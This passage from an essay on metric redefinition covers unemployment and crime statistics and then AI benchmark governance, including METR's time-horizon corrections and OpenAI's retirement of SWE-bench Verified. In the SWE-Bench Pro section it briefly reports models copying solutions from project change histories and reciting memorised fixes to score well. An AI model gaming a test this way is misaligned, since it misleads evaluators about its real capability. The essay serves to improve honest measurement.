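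The remaining objection was cost. A full monthly survey would have cost £8 million to £10 million a year, according to The Independent's *Measurement of jobless total to be improved*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which Holt by then headed, found it could produce a monthly figure from the existing quarterly surveys for about £250,000 extra. In 1998 it made the survey-based measure the headline figure.

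The claimant count continued as a secondary series, and it later showed that an administrative count can exaggerate a problem as well as hide one. Universal Credit, a benefit introduced from 2013, requires more people to look for work, so more of them entered the count. London Datastore's *The impact of the roll-out of Universal Credit on the Claimant Count* explains that the ONS eventually removed the count from its labour market bulletins because it might mislead.

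### China takes students out

China's National Bureau of Statistics has tracked unemployment among urban 16- to 24-year-olds since 2018. The rate reached 21.3% in June 2023, its third monthly record in a row. On 15 August the bureau stopped publishing it, partly because it wanted more research on students who look for a job before they graduate, Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune. The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 with a December rate of 14.9% that excluded students.

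The bureau's head, Kang Yi, argued that a student's main task is to study. He said the old rate mixed students looking for part-time work with graduates who needed to earn a living, and that a rate without students would help the government target its employment policies better. According to the Shanghai news site Kankanews, he added that the urban population aged 16 to 24 included nearly 62 million students and only about 34 million others. Because many Chinese have only just graduated at 24, the bureau also began to publish a rate for non-students aged 25 to 29, which stood at 6.1%.

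Much of this is reasonable. A graduate's year without work is a more serious problem than a student's lack of a weekend job, and the extra age group shows whether graduates settle into work later. But the figure of 62 million is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unemployment rate covers only people who are working or looking for work, so most full-time students would not have been in the old rate. The usual international definition also counts students who are looking for work and available for it, so the new Chinese rate is harder to compare with other countries' rates.

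English-speaking readers could easily misunderstand the change. Cheng (2024) wrote in *Nation's job market remains steady in 2023*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that the bureau had excluded college students. But the Chinese statement refers to everyone still enrolled in education, which for this age group includes school pupils.

Removing students lowers the youth unemployment rate only if students have a higher unemployment rate than other young people, and the bureau could have calculated the students' rate from its own survey. Suppose 30 million young non-students are working or looking for work and 15% of them are unemployed. Add 3 million students who are also working or looking for work. If half of those students are unemployed, the combined rate is 18.2%, and removing them lowers it to 15%. If only 5% of them are unemployed, the combined rate is 14.1%, and removing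 them raises it to 15%.

It published no such calculation with the new figure. The old series ended in June and the new one began in December, so no month had both rates. Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) noted that the bureau had also released no past figures under the new definition. Youth unemployment in China usually rises in summer, when students graduate, and falls in winter. Some of the 6.4-point drop was therefore probably seasonal and some came from the new definition, but outsiders could not tell how much each contributed or whether the job market had improved.

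Michelle Lam, an economist at the bank Société Générale, raised a further problem in the same article. Young people who expect to find no job may stay at university for a master's degree. The new definition excludes them from the statistics, so a worse job market could push some of the people it harms out of the count.

The new rate has not stayed low. It reached 18.9% in August 2026, matching the highest level since the current method began (Cheng, 2026, *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*). By October it had fallen to 17.2% (Eastmoney, 2026, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*). These figures can be compared with the 14.9% of December 2023, allowing for seasonal differences, but they cannot show whether youth unemployment is above or below its June 2023 level.

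### Crimes that never reach the count

In England and Wales, the police are supposed to record a crime if a victim's report probably amounts to one in law and no credible evidence contradicts it. The rule, in force nationally since 2002, does not require proof. A reported crime can still be left out of the figures if an officer records it as an incident instead, or if someone later cancels the record on the ground that no crime took place. An officer can also record it as a less serious offence. A burglary becomes criminal damage if the officer notes the broken door but not the attempt to get in, and a robbery becomes a theft if the report leaves out the threat.

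In November 2013 James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police, told a parliamentary committee that such practices were routine. He had analysed his force's data and found burglaries and robberies recorded as lesser offences, and he believed the force was under-recording sexual offences by more than a fifth. Retired officers gave similar evidence about other forces. They blamed performance targets, which rewarded commanders for lower crime figures. The head of the Metropolitan Police conceded there was some truth in Patrick's account.

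The ONS had also compared police figures with a large household survey that asks people about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. Between 2006–07 and 2011–12, the police figures fell by 33% and the survey's figures for similar crimes fell by 17%. Fewer victims going to the police could explain part of the gap, but the ONS suspected that officers were also following the recording rule less closely.

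In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, a watchdog set up under a 2007 law, removed the label "National Statistics" from police-recorded crime figures. The label certifies that official figures meet the watchdog's standards. Readers still got the series, along with a public warning about it.

The national police inspectorate then measured the problem by auditing all 43 territorial forces in 2014. It published the results that November in *Crime-recording: making the victim count*. Auditors started from what the public had told the police, decided which crimes the rule required the force to record, and looked for the matching records. The sample of roughly 10,000 crimes was large enough for a national estimate but too small for reliable rates for each force.

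The police had failed to record about 19% of these crimes, equivalent to more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences, but only 11% for burglary. The auditors also checked 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and found 664 wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases. The inspectorate blamed much of the failure on poor training and supervision. However, 39% of the staff with recording duties who answered its survey said performance targets or other pressures were distorting decisions.

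An audit that starts from reports to the police can't find crimes that nobody reported, or reports that an officer never wrote down. The true share may therefore have been higher than 19%.

Later inspections found that the police had improved, and by the early 2020s they were recording about 92% of reported crime. Some forces still did worse than this average. Greater Manchester Police failed to record more than a fifth of reported crimes, about 80,000, in the year to June 2020. The improvement also distorted the trend in the opposite direction. If the public reports the same number of crimes and the police go from recording 81% of them to recording 92%, recorded crime rises by about 14%. The ONS warned readers that part of the sharp rise in recorded violence after 2014 reflected better recording.

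An AI developer that logs its models' harmful actions could have the same problem. Its staff might file a harmful action as a software bug or a user's mistake, and the incident count would fall even though the written definition of an incident hadn't changed. If they later classified actions more carefully, the count would rise even if the models behaved no worse.

### Three questions about a change

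The cases suggest three checks for anyone who suspects a redefinition: whether the publisher announced the change in advance, whether it justified the change before it knew the effect on the figures, and whether it published figures on the old basis alongside the new ones.

| | Britain, 1982 | China, 2024 | Police recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in advance | Yes, more than a year ahead | The suspension, yes; the new definition came with its first figure | No |
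| Justified before the effect was known | Yes; ministers expected about a quarter of the actual fall | Doubtful; it followed three record highs and five months of unpublished work | No justification |
| Figures on the old basis | For the past twelve months, then none | None | None; an audit later estimated the gap |

The best protection against a convenient choice of definition is to make the choice before the results are known. China's argument about students was as good in 2018 as in 2023, but the bureau acted on it only after the rate had become embarrassing. Argentina's new basket invites the same doubt, because the economy minister tied its introduction to lower inflation. Officials who give a good reason late may still be sincere, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise.

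Figures on the old basis matter more to a reader who only wants to know the trend, because they make it possible to subtract the effect of the change. The FBI, for example, kept publishing figures on its old definition of rape for several years after widening it. Tebbit could not keep publishing the old figures once jobseekers stopped registering. An AI developer that replaces a benchmark can usually keep reporting results on the old one, because it can keep the old questions and harness and run new models on them too.

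The test does not work on the police figures, since nobody announced or admitted a change. Patrick and his colleagues, the household survey and finally the audit exposed it. Besides answering the three questions, a publisher therefore needs an outside check that its staff still apply the definition as written.

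## Write the definition down and announce every revision

Nobody can show that a definition has changed if it was never written down. Because the rule for recording burglaries was in writing, James Patrick could show that London's police were misrecording them. AI benchmarks are often only partly defined in writing. The paper that introduces a benchmark describes the questions and the marking, but a score also depends on default settings, details of the code and whichever model is acting as judge at the time. A publisher who wants changes to be visible has to record all of this and tell readers when any of it changes.

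### What a specification sheet has to contain

A loose description of the scoring rule can hide large differences in results. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries. The usual rule marks a query as correct only if it returns the same result as one reference query. The paper's alternative, also called ROSE, asks a reasoning model whether the query answers the question, then uses the reference query to challenge that verdict. On a set of 500 questions, GPT-4 scored 49.0% and GPT-5 scored 55.7% under the usual rule. Under ROSE, they scored 66.5% and 88.9%. The gain between the two models was therefore about 7 points under the usual rule and 22 under ROSE, yet "accuracy on 500 database questions" would describe either metric.

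How scores are aggregated can matter as much. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) ranked the 54 models on a public leaderboard by their average score across ten tasks, then by their worst score. The two top fives had no model in common.

Exclusions are easier to overlook. SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software bugs, has 500 problems. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, publishes scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that cover only the 484 problems it could validate on its own infrastructure. A model that solves 400 of the 500 problems scores 80%. On the 484, the same model would score 82.6% if it had failed all 16 excluded problems, or 79.3% if it had solved them all. Epoch AI states how many problems it uses, so readers can account for the difference.

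A full sheet for a benchmark needs eight entries.

| Entry | What to record | A change that would otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Item set | Every test item, in one file with a fingerprint | Someone corrects an answer key |
| Model | The provider's dated snapshot and all settings | The provider compresses the model but keeps its name |
| Harness | Code version, prompts and tools | The software starts to retry failed steps |
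| Budget | Tokens and time per attempt, number of attempts | The best of eight attempts replaces the average of eight |
| Judge | Model snapshot, instructions, and agreement with human markers | The provider updates the judge |
| Scoring code | Code version, and the rule for crashes, time-outs and refusals | Refusals no longer count as failures |
| Exclusions | Each item left out, and why | Sixteen hard items disappear |
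| Aggregation | Formula, weights and any threshold | An average over categories replaces an average over items |

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can recover the file from the string. The publisher of a test whose questions must stay secret can therefore release the fingerprint today, and an auditor who sees the questions next year can confirm that they are the same ones. The fingerprint shows only that something changed, so the publisher still needs a log of the changes. It also can't show that the questions were any good, or that the publisher ran all of them.

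The rule for crashes belongs on the sheet because a testing harness can record them as successes. Gilda and Gilda built a harness for testing AI agents on research tasks, and two of its components, written in different programming languages, had different defaults for the same value. This caused the harness to record every failed script as a success. Their ordinary software tests missed the error, and they found it only by going through the database. They also had to revise the format of their results 13 times in five weeks. They warn that without version numbers, an analysis script will compare scores that don't belong together and raise no error.

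### When a change needs a new version number

If publishers issue a new version for every corrected typo, readers will stop paying attention to version numbers. A workable rule is to assign a new version number to any change that would move the score of an anchor, meaning a model the publisher can test both before and after the change. The publisher then reports every score with its version number and records smaller changes in the log.

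Applying the rule takes little work if the change affects only the marking. The publisher keeps the anchors' old answers and marks them again under the new marking rule. Because the answers are the same, any difference in scores comes from the marking. If the judge is a model, the publisher should have it mark each answer several times, because its verdicts can vary. Checking a new harness or budget takes more work, because the publisher has to run the anchors again and their scores vary by chance. The publisher should first run each anchor several times on the old version to measure that variation.

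I would add three conditions. The anchors should include weak, middling and strong models, since a change can affect only one group. After each change, the publisher should compare the anchors' scores with those from the first release under the current version number, not with last month's. Otherwise five changes that each add 0.4 points, all within the noise, can add two points without anyone issuing a new version. And a change in the concept or the threshold should get a new version number even if no anchor's score moves, because the metric then means something different.

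ROSE tags every score with the judge model's name and release month, such as "o3-2504" for the o3 of April 2025. It does this because several models can serve as judge, and they differ in how well they agree with human experts. On 585 examples the experts had marked, agreement was 80% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% for DeepSeek-R1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. Pei and colleagues replace the default judge only if a candidate agrees better with the experts on all four of their measures. Old scores stay public under their old tag.

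The replacement rule is the best part of this because it doesn't depend on how the new judge changes anyone's ranking. The tag is too short because it leaves out the judge's instructions and the item set, and a provider can change a model within a month. Better agreement with experts also doesn't make scores from the old and new judges comparable.

### Scheduled updates, method changes and errors

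The British Statistics Commission's *Revisions to Economic Statistics* (2004) pointed out that official statistics are mostly estimates, not facts like cricket scores, so revising them needn't suggest incompetence. *Revisions Policy for Official Statistics* (Carson, Khawaja and Morrison, 2003; reissued by the IMF in 2004) treats revisions as a matter of good government. If an office publishes in advance when and why it will revise, outsiders can tell an ordinary revision from a politically convenient one. The paper collects good practices from many countries, and most of its advice depends on the type of revision. Eurostat similarly distinguishes routine, major and unscheduled revisions.

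Scheduled updates need a calendar because they add information that was always going to arrive late, such as the slower half of a survey. The United States has had strict rules on this since the Nixon administration drew wide criticism in 1971 for the way it presented unemployment figures, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*. The office's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) requires agencies to publish the next year's release dates in advance, mark figures as preliminary or revised, and issue routine revisions only in the regular reports. Government employees outside the agency had to wait an hour after a release before commenting, a delay the office reconsidered in its *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024). The directive now covers 36 indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal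 Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*.

Fixed dates stop a publisher from holding back a bad figure until a better moment, a protection that Greece's statistics office lacked in 2009.

Method changes need the longest notice. Under the US directive, an agency must announce a change to a monthly or quarterly series at least three reports before the first affected. For weekly and annual series, the minimum is three months. Where possible, the public gets a chance to comment. The first report under the new method must fully describe the change and its impact. The European committee CMFB (2007) asks for special care with major revisions because they can change people's assessment of the whole economy.

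In 1999 the US began to count software as investment in its national accounts. Together with similar improvements, this raised measured economic growth in the late 1990s by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The agency responsible publicises such changes in advance, saves them for a big revision about every five years, and recalculates earlier figures to match. These practices help answer a sceptic who might call the change a flattering redefinition. Australia did even more before it adopted a new international standard for its balance of payments. It published sample tables with draft figures, consulted the main users, and changed its plans in response.

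Carson and colleagues recommend making major changes every four to six years. That is much too slow for AI, where a new test can be nearly exhausted within a year. Even three months' notice may be impractical for a developer that releases models more often than that. AI publishers can still copy the order of events, and should announce the new version, with its specification sheet, before they test the first model it will apply to.

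Error corrections can't be announced in advance, and delay makes them worse. Eurostat immediately corrects errors in the headline figures of its news releases, contacts everyone who received the original, and publishes a new version with an explanation, marked "revised". It corrects less significant errors within 30 working days. Carson and colleagues praise the Philippines for how it handled a much larger error. The country had overstated its current account surplus for several years because it had undercounted imports. The government and the IMF explained that bank records of imports no longer existed after a liberalisation, so officials had to collect the data from many companies. They also stated which other figures were unaffected.

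| Kind of change | Example for an AI metric | Notice it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled update | Results for new models, late incident reports | Dates published in advance; changed figures marked as revised |
| Method change | New items, judge, harness or weights | Announcement before the first affected test; description and size of the effect with the first new figure |
| Error correction | A bug in the scoring code | None in advance; immediate correction with old figure, new figure and cause |

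A publisher can evade the notice period by calling a method change a bug fix. The way to tell them apart is to check whether the old figure follows from the written definition in the specification sheet. If it does, the publisher is changing the method, however silly the old rule was; otherwise, the publisher is correcting an error. WorkBench's rule about the end date in a file name was silly, but dropping it was a method change if the rule was part of the written marking scheme.

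### METR's correction of March 2026

A good example of an error notice comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR publishes time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. At the time of the correction, the test suite had about 230 tasks, which take humans between one second and more than 20 hours, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

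$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- $p$ is the model's chance of success at a task.
- $t$ is the length of the task.
- $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t = h$.
- $\beta$ (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The program was supposed to find the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results. Until 3 March 2026, it also subtracted a penalty that grew with $\beta^2$. Such penalties, known as regularization, are a standard way to keep a fit from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve slightly too flat.

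A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose a strong model's results fix the curve at 80% success on two-hour tasks. Putting $p = 0.8$ into the formula gives $h = 2 \times 4^{1/\beta}$ hours. The horizon is 8 hours with $\beta = 1$ but 9.3 hours with a flatter $\beta = 0.9$, because the curve takes longer to fall to 50%. If a weak model's results fix the curve at 20% success on eight-minute tasks, it reaches 50% only on shorter tasks, and the same change in $\beta$ lowers its horizon from 2 minutes to 1.7. These numbers are invented, but METR found the same pattern in its results. The penalty had raised the horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and had less effect on those in between. Removing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

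The error was small relative to METR's confidence intervals, which often allow for a factor of two in either direction, but it exaggerated the trend because it pushed the newest models up and the oldest down. If a new model's horizon is 25% too high and an old one's is right, the series overstates growth by about a third of a doubling. A publisher that checked changes on a single mid-range anchor could easily have missed the error.

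METR's technical note on the correction gives the date of the fix and prints both the faulty and the correct formula. It explains which models' horizons the penalty had raised and which it had lowered, and it compares the old and new horizons for every model. It also mentions that the penalty is still in the code, with a setting that makes it negligible, because this was simpler to program.

The note then checks for other problems, because one clear mistake makes others more likely. Much of this section concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time, at about 12 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks cut its horizon to about 7 hours. A handful of tasks in optimising AI software accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere, so METR thinks the high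 scores are real.

Opus 4.6 would have had a lower horizon, 9 hours instead of 12, if it had made no mistakes on tasks under 15 minutes. A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, which pushes the 50% point outwards.

METR also tried a curve with the same steepness for every model. It predicted results on held-out tasks better than the method in use, and it would have put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. The note reports this as an alternative, so readers who prefer another curve can see what difference it makes, but keeps the published method. I think that was right, because most of the alternatives would have made recent models look less capable, and hence less dangerous, and slipping one in with a bug fix would have changed the method without notice.

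### Keep every vintage

A correction creates a second version of the historical data, and the first version is still useful. The US statistics agency made three estimates of the annualized rate of economic growth for the first quarter of 2002.

| Estimate | Published | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| "Advance" | April 2002 | 5.8% |
| "Preliminary" | May 2002 | 5.6% |
| "Final" | June 2002 | 6.1% |

The latest figure is the one to use for measuring how the economy did, but judging whether a central banker made a sensible decision at the start of June 2002 requires the 5.6% that was available then. Carson and colleagues make this point in a footnote about researchers who study policymakers. Such research becomes impossible if the agency overwrites its old figures.

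The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis therefore archive vintages, Philadelphia in its Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists and St. Louis in a database called ALFRED. Each row in Philadelphia's spreadsheets is a period and each column is a vintage, so a row shows how the estimate for one period changed over the years, while a column shows the whole series as economists saw it on a given date.

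Vintages also show how far to trust a first estimate. The policy paper *Official revisions to SA national accounts data* compared first and final figures for South Africa from 1984 to 2003. It found a 30% chance that the final growth rate of total domestic spending would differ by more than five percentage points from the first release. Revisions also raised GDP growth more often than chance would explain. US agencies must check their own revisions for such a bias and correct it. The agency that publishes GDP also tells readers how much a new figure is likely to change. When it put growth in late 2002 at 0.7%, it added that the next two releases were unlikely to move it below 0.1% or above 1.6%.

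A publisher of AI safety metrics can easily save a dated copy of the results table each time it publishes, along with the specification sheet, the code and the models' answers. Suppose a developer released a model in February because a score was below its danger threshold, and the evaluator corrected the score in March. An investigator would need the corrected score to judge the model, but would also need the February score to judge whether the developer's decision was reasonable at the time.

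### Freezing, revising or retiring a benchmark

Benchmarks become less useful when models reach the top of the scale, the answers leak into training data, or somebody discovers that many of the questions are wrong. The publisher can then leave the test unchanged, revise it, or retire it.

Freezing a test keeps its series of results intact and takes almost no effort. Even a test that every new model passes can still give warning if one suddenly fails. But a frozen test keeps its mistakes, and its answers continue to leak. Revising the test fixes the mistakes but breaks the series, and it helps less with leaks because the new questions start leaking once they are published. Retiring the test stops people from relying on a number that no longer means much, but it also ends the series, and the replacement may be no better.

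The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and uses hidden tests to check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so it had engineers review 1,699 problems and published 500 good ones in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark was partly a safety metric. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework.

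In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, too many problems were still faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned. Second, the test was contaminated. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite the official fix or exact details of the problem for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone.

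The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would soon have had to come from faulty problems, where having seen the answer helps a lot. This is enough reason to stop relying on the test, but OpenAI's claim that improvements no longer reflect real ability is somewhat stronger than its evidence, because it did not show how many points of any model's score came from memory.

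OpenAI's disclosure was weaker than its analysis. It explained the switch only after making it, writing that it had already stopped reporting the scores and had been reporting another test, SWE-Bench Pro, "in the last months". It did not publish scores on just the sound problems, which would have given readers scores they could keep using. Epoch AI kept the old test on its site with the label "Flawed", so readers can still follow the series but are warned about it.

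OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after a similar audit of the test's 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI put the share at about 30%. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already removed the test from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

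Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some tasks were broken in the model's favour, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's retraction was candid but named no replacement from outside the company. Anyone following its coding scores since 2024 has had to switch tests once, only to hear that the second test was also unsound.

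Tests are hard to trace through OpenAI's other documents. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 came with research-style reports, while the company described later models in a mix of system cards (reports on a model's safety and testing), release notes and product pages that are not fully comparable. GPT-5 is also several models with a router that chooses between them, so even the "model" entry on the specification sheet is no longer simple.

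### Deciding in advance when to stop

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, proposed a procedure for retiring tests. They list seven grounds:

- Models have reached the top of the scale.
- The answers have leaked.
- The mix of items is unbalanced, so that a model can score well by always giving the most common answer.
- Too many answers in the key are wrong. One earlier study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed in MMLU, a popular knowledge test.
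- The task no longer matters.
- An assumption behind the test no longer holds.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has shifted.

Some of these call for a partial retirement, in which the publisher fixes or removes the bad items and issues a new version. An obsolete task usually means retiring the whole test. In either case, the publisher issues a report with the reasons and evidence, the version affected, a timetable, any replacement, and advice on interpreting old results. It then announces the retirement wherever it first announced the test, and archives the data and code. Because authors sometimes abandon their tests, the proposal would also let governments or industry bodies retire one, subject to an appeal. The EU's AI Office, for instance, could keep a list of retired tests for dangerous capabilities.

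San Joaquin and colleagues worry mainly that developers will keep using tests that make their models look good. A developer can just as easily do the opposite and point out a test's faults only once its new model does badly on it. Their criteria deliberately include no numerical limits, so they don't prevent this. A publisher can set its own limits when it launches the test, for example by committing to retire it once the best model passes 95% of the sound items, or once an audit finds more than 10% of the items faulty. Gilda and Gilda would also give every score an expiry date. They concede that people could rerun an old test just to renew the date, but a renewed date would at least show that somebody had run the test again.

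### How developers choose their tests

Current practice is a long way from this. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% (about 146) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% (about 89) appeared in only one release. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

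These figures don't prove that developers drop tests when the results disappoint. The data cover one year, so a test that came out in November had little chance to appear twice. They also cover announcements aimed at the public and not system cards, where developers put most of their safety results. Even so, a reader comparing two developers, or two models from the same developer, would often have found no test in common.

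The problem is probably worse, because Baack and colleagues had to standardize the benchmark names and usually counted variants of a test as one benchmark. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, also changes its questions over time, but some announcements gave a score without dating the version, so the researchers had to infer the date from that of the release. Two scores under the same name may therefore come from different questions.

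A developer can currently end a series of test results by leaving the test out of its next announcement, without telling readers. To prevent this, each new system card should list every test from the previous one, with its version number and either a result or the words "not run" and a reason. The developer could still drop any test, but it would have to say so in writing.

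## Change a metric without losing the comparison with the past

Readers can see from a version number that two scores may not be comparable, but not whether AI became safer between them. To judge that, they need to know what the score on the old test would have been at the later date. A publisher who plans ahead can usually measure this, or at least estimate it, but doing so may be impossible once the old models are gone.

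### The missing number

Call a figure under the old definition $O$ and a figure under the new one $N$, and mark the earlier date with 1 and the later date with 2. The publisher has released $O_1$ and $N_2$. Adding and subtracting $O_2$ gives

$$N_2 - O_1 = (O_2 - O_1) + (N_2 - O_2)$$

- $O_2 - O_1$ is the real change, as the old definition measures it.
- $N_2 - O_2$ is the gap between the two definitions at the later date.

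In the city with the delivery robots, the count fell from 120 to 90 but the real change is 0, so the gap is −30. If accidents rise to 160, the count stays at 120 even though the real change is +40, so the gap is −40.

A publisher can also work out $N_1$, the earlier figure under the new definition. The two methods can give different results. With 160 accidents in the second year, the old rule shows 40 more accidents than before and the new one shows 30 more. Both are increases of a third, because a quarter of the accidents are minor in each year, so it makes sense here to compare ratios instead of differences. If neither the difference nor the ratio stays constant, the two definitions give different trends, and the publisher should print both.

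### Four ways to find it

In a parallel run, the publisher measures the metric under both definitions over the same period. The United States did this before it redesigned the survey behind its unemployment rate in January 1994. For a year and a half, interviewers used the new questionnaire with a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month while the main survey kept the old one. Over a year, the new version gave an unemployment rate of 7.6% and the old one 7.1%, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics told users to expect a jump of about half a percentage point.

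The bureau then swapped the questionnaires, giving the old one to the smaller sample for the first months of 1994. This helped show that much of the half-point difference came from the smaller sample itself, not from the questions. The bureau's economists later cut their estimate of the new questionnaire's effect to less than 0.1 point, which could have been chance. Without the swap, users might have kept subtracting the full half point to adjust for the new questionnaire.

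The gap can be much larger if the concept being measured widens. The FBI's old definition of rape covered only the forcible rape of women, while the new one includes male victims and does not require force. For 2013, the FBI later estimated about 82,000 rapes under the old definition and about 114,000 under the new one, or 38% more. Some police forces had not yet switched to the new definition, so these totals are partly estimates.

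Double coding applies both definitions to the same cases. Before the US adopted a new international classification of diseases for its 1999 death statistics, coders classified most 1996 deaths under both the old and new rules. For each cause of death, dividing the new count by the old one gives a comparability ratio. The ratio was 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia, because the new rules more often treated pneumonia as a consequence of another disease. It was 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease.

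These ratios prevented a serious misreading of recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia, which fell 31%, from about 91,900 in 1998 to 63,700 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio gives about 64,100, so the new rules caused nearly all of the fall.

A backcast recomputes past figures using current methods. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does not normally revise the consumer price index when its methods improve, partly because contracts and benefits depend on the published figures. It therefore keeps a separate research series that applies current methods to the years since 1978. Official inflation for 1980 was 13.5%, but it is about 11% in the research series, mainly because the bureau now treats the cost of owning a home differently. Unlike the British backcasts of unemployment, this one leaves the original figures in place.

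Using anchors takes the least work of these methods, because the publisher measures only some cases under both definitions and uses them to estimate the gap for the rest. Exam boards use anchors when they repeat a few of last year's questions in this year's paper.

For most AI metrics, at least one of these methods will work. A new scoring rule requires double coding of saved answers, and a new harness requires a parallel run. A new set of tasks requires testing either every old model on it (a backcast) or a few old models as anchors.

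### METR's new task suite

In January 2026 METR updated its time horizons from version 1.0 to 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept, because some had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. For 13 of these 53, it changed only the estimate of how long the task takes a human, which can change a model's horizon even if the model's answers stay the same. It left the other 102 tasks unchanged, which is less than half of the new suite.

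At the same time, METR replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had one under version 1.0. METR's release lists the old and new horizons for seven of those 14.

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
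| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

From GPT-4 1106 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old version and 59-fold on the new one. Someone who took GPT-4's old figure and GPT-5's new one would get 25-fold, which is not the growth on either version. For ratios, the decomposition multiplies instead of adding:

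$$\frac{214}{8.5} = \frac{138}{8.5} \times \frac{214}{138} \approx 16 \times 1.55 \approx 25$$

The other route uses GPT-4's new figure and gives 59 × 0.42, which is also 25. The two routes differ so much because the new suite lowered the weaker model's horizon and raised the stronger one's.

Neither 16 nor 59 is a mistake, but both are imprecise. On version 1.1, METR's confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes for GPT-4 1106 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. A reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, suggests why GPT-4's horizon moved so easily. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI and found that difficulty generally rises with the time a human needs, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If a model finds 4-minute and 8-minute tasks about equally hard, a slight change in its success rate can double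 or halve its horizon. So the fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may reflect only a small difference in how well GPT-4 did.

### Was it the tasks or the harness?

Changing the tasks and the harness together makes it harder to tell which one changed a score. METR dealt with this by running three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks with old and new harnesses.

| Horizon in minutes | Old tasks, old harness | Old tasks, new harness | New tasks, old harness | New tasks, new harness |
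|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The harness made almost no difference on the new tasks. METR concludes that the changes come mostly from the tasks and chance, and relatively little from the harness. This looks right for the newer models but is less clear for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell by a third when METR changed only the harness. GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher under Vivaria across the old tasks, so something in the old prompts or tools probably suited them.

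The order of the changes matters too. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% with the old harness and by 53% with the new one. A publisher who ran only one of these comparisons would have reported one figure for the tasks' effect, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

### What happened to the trend

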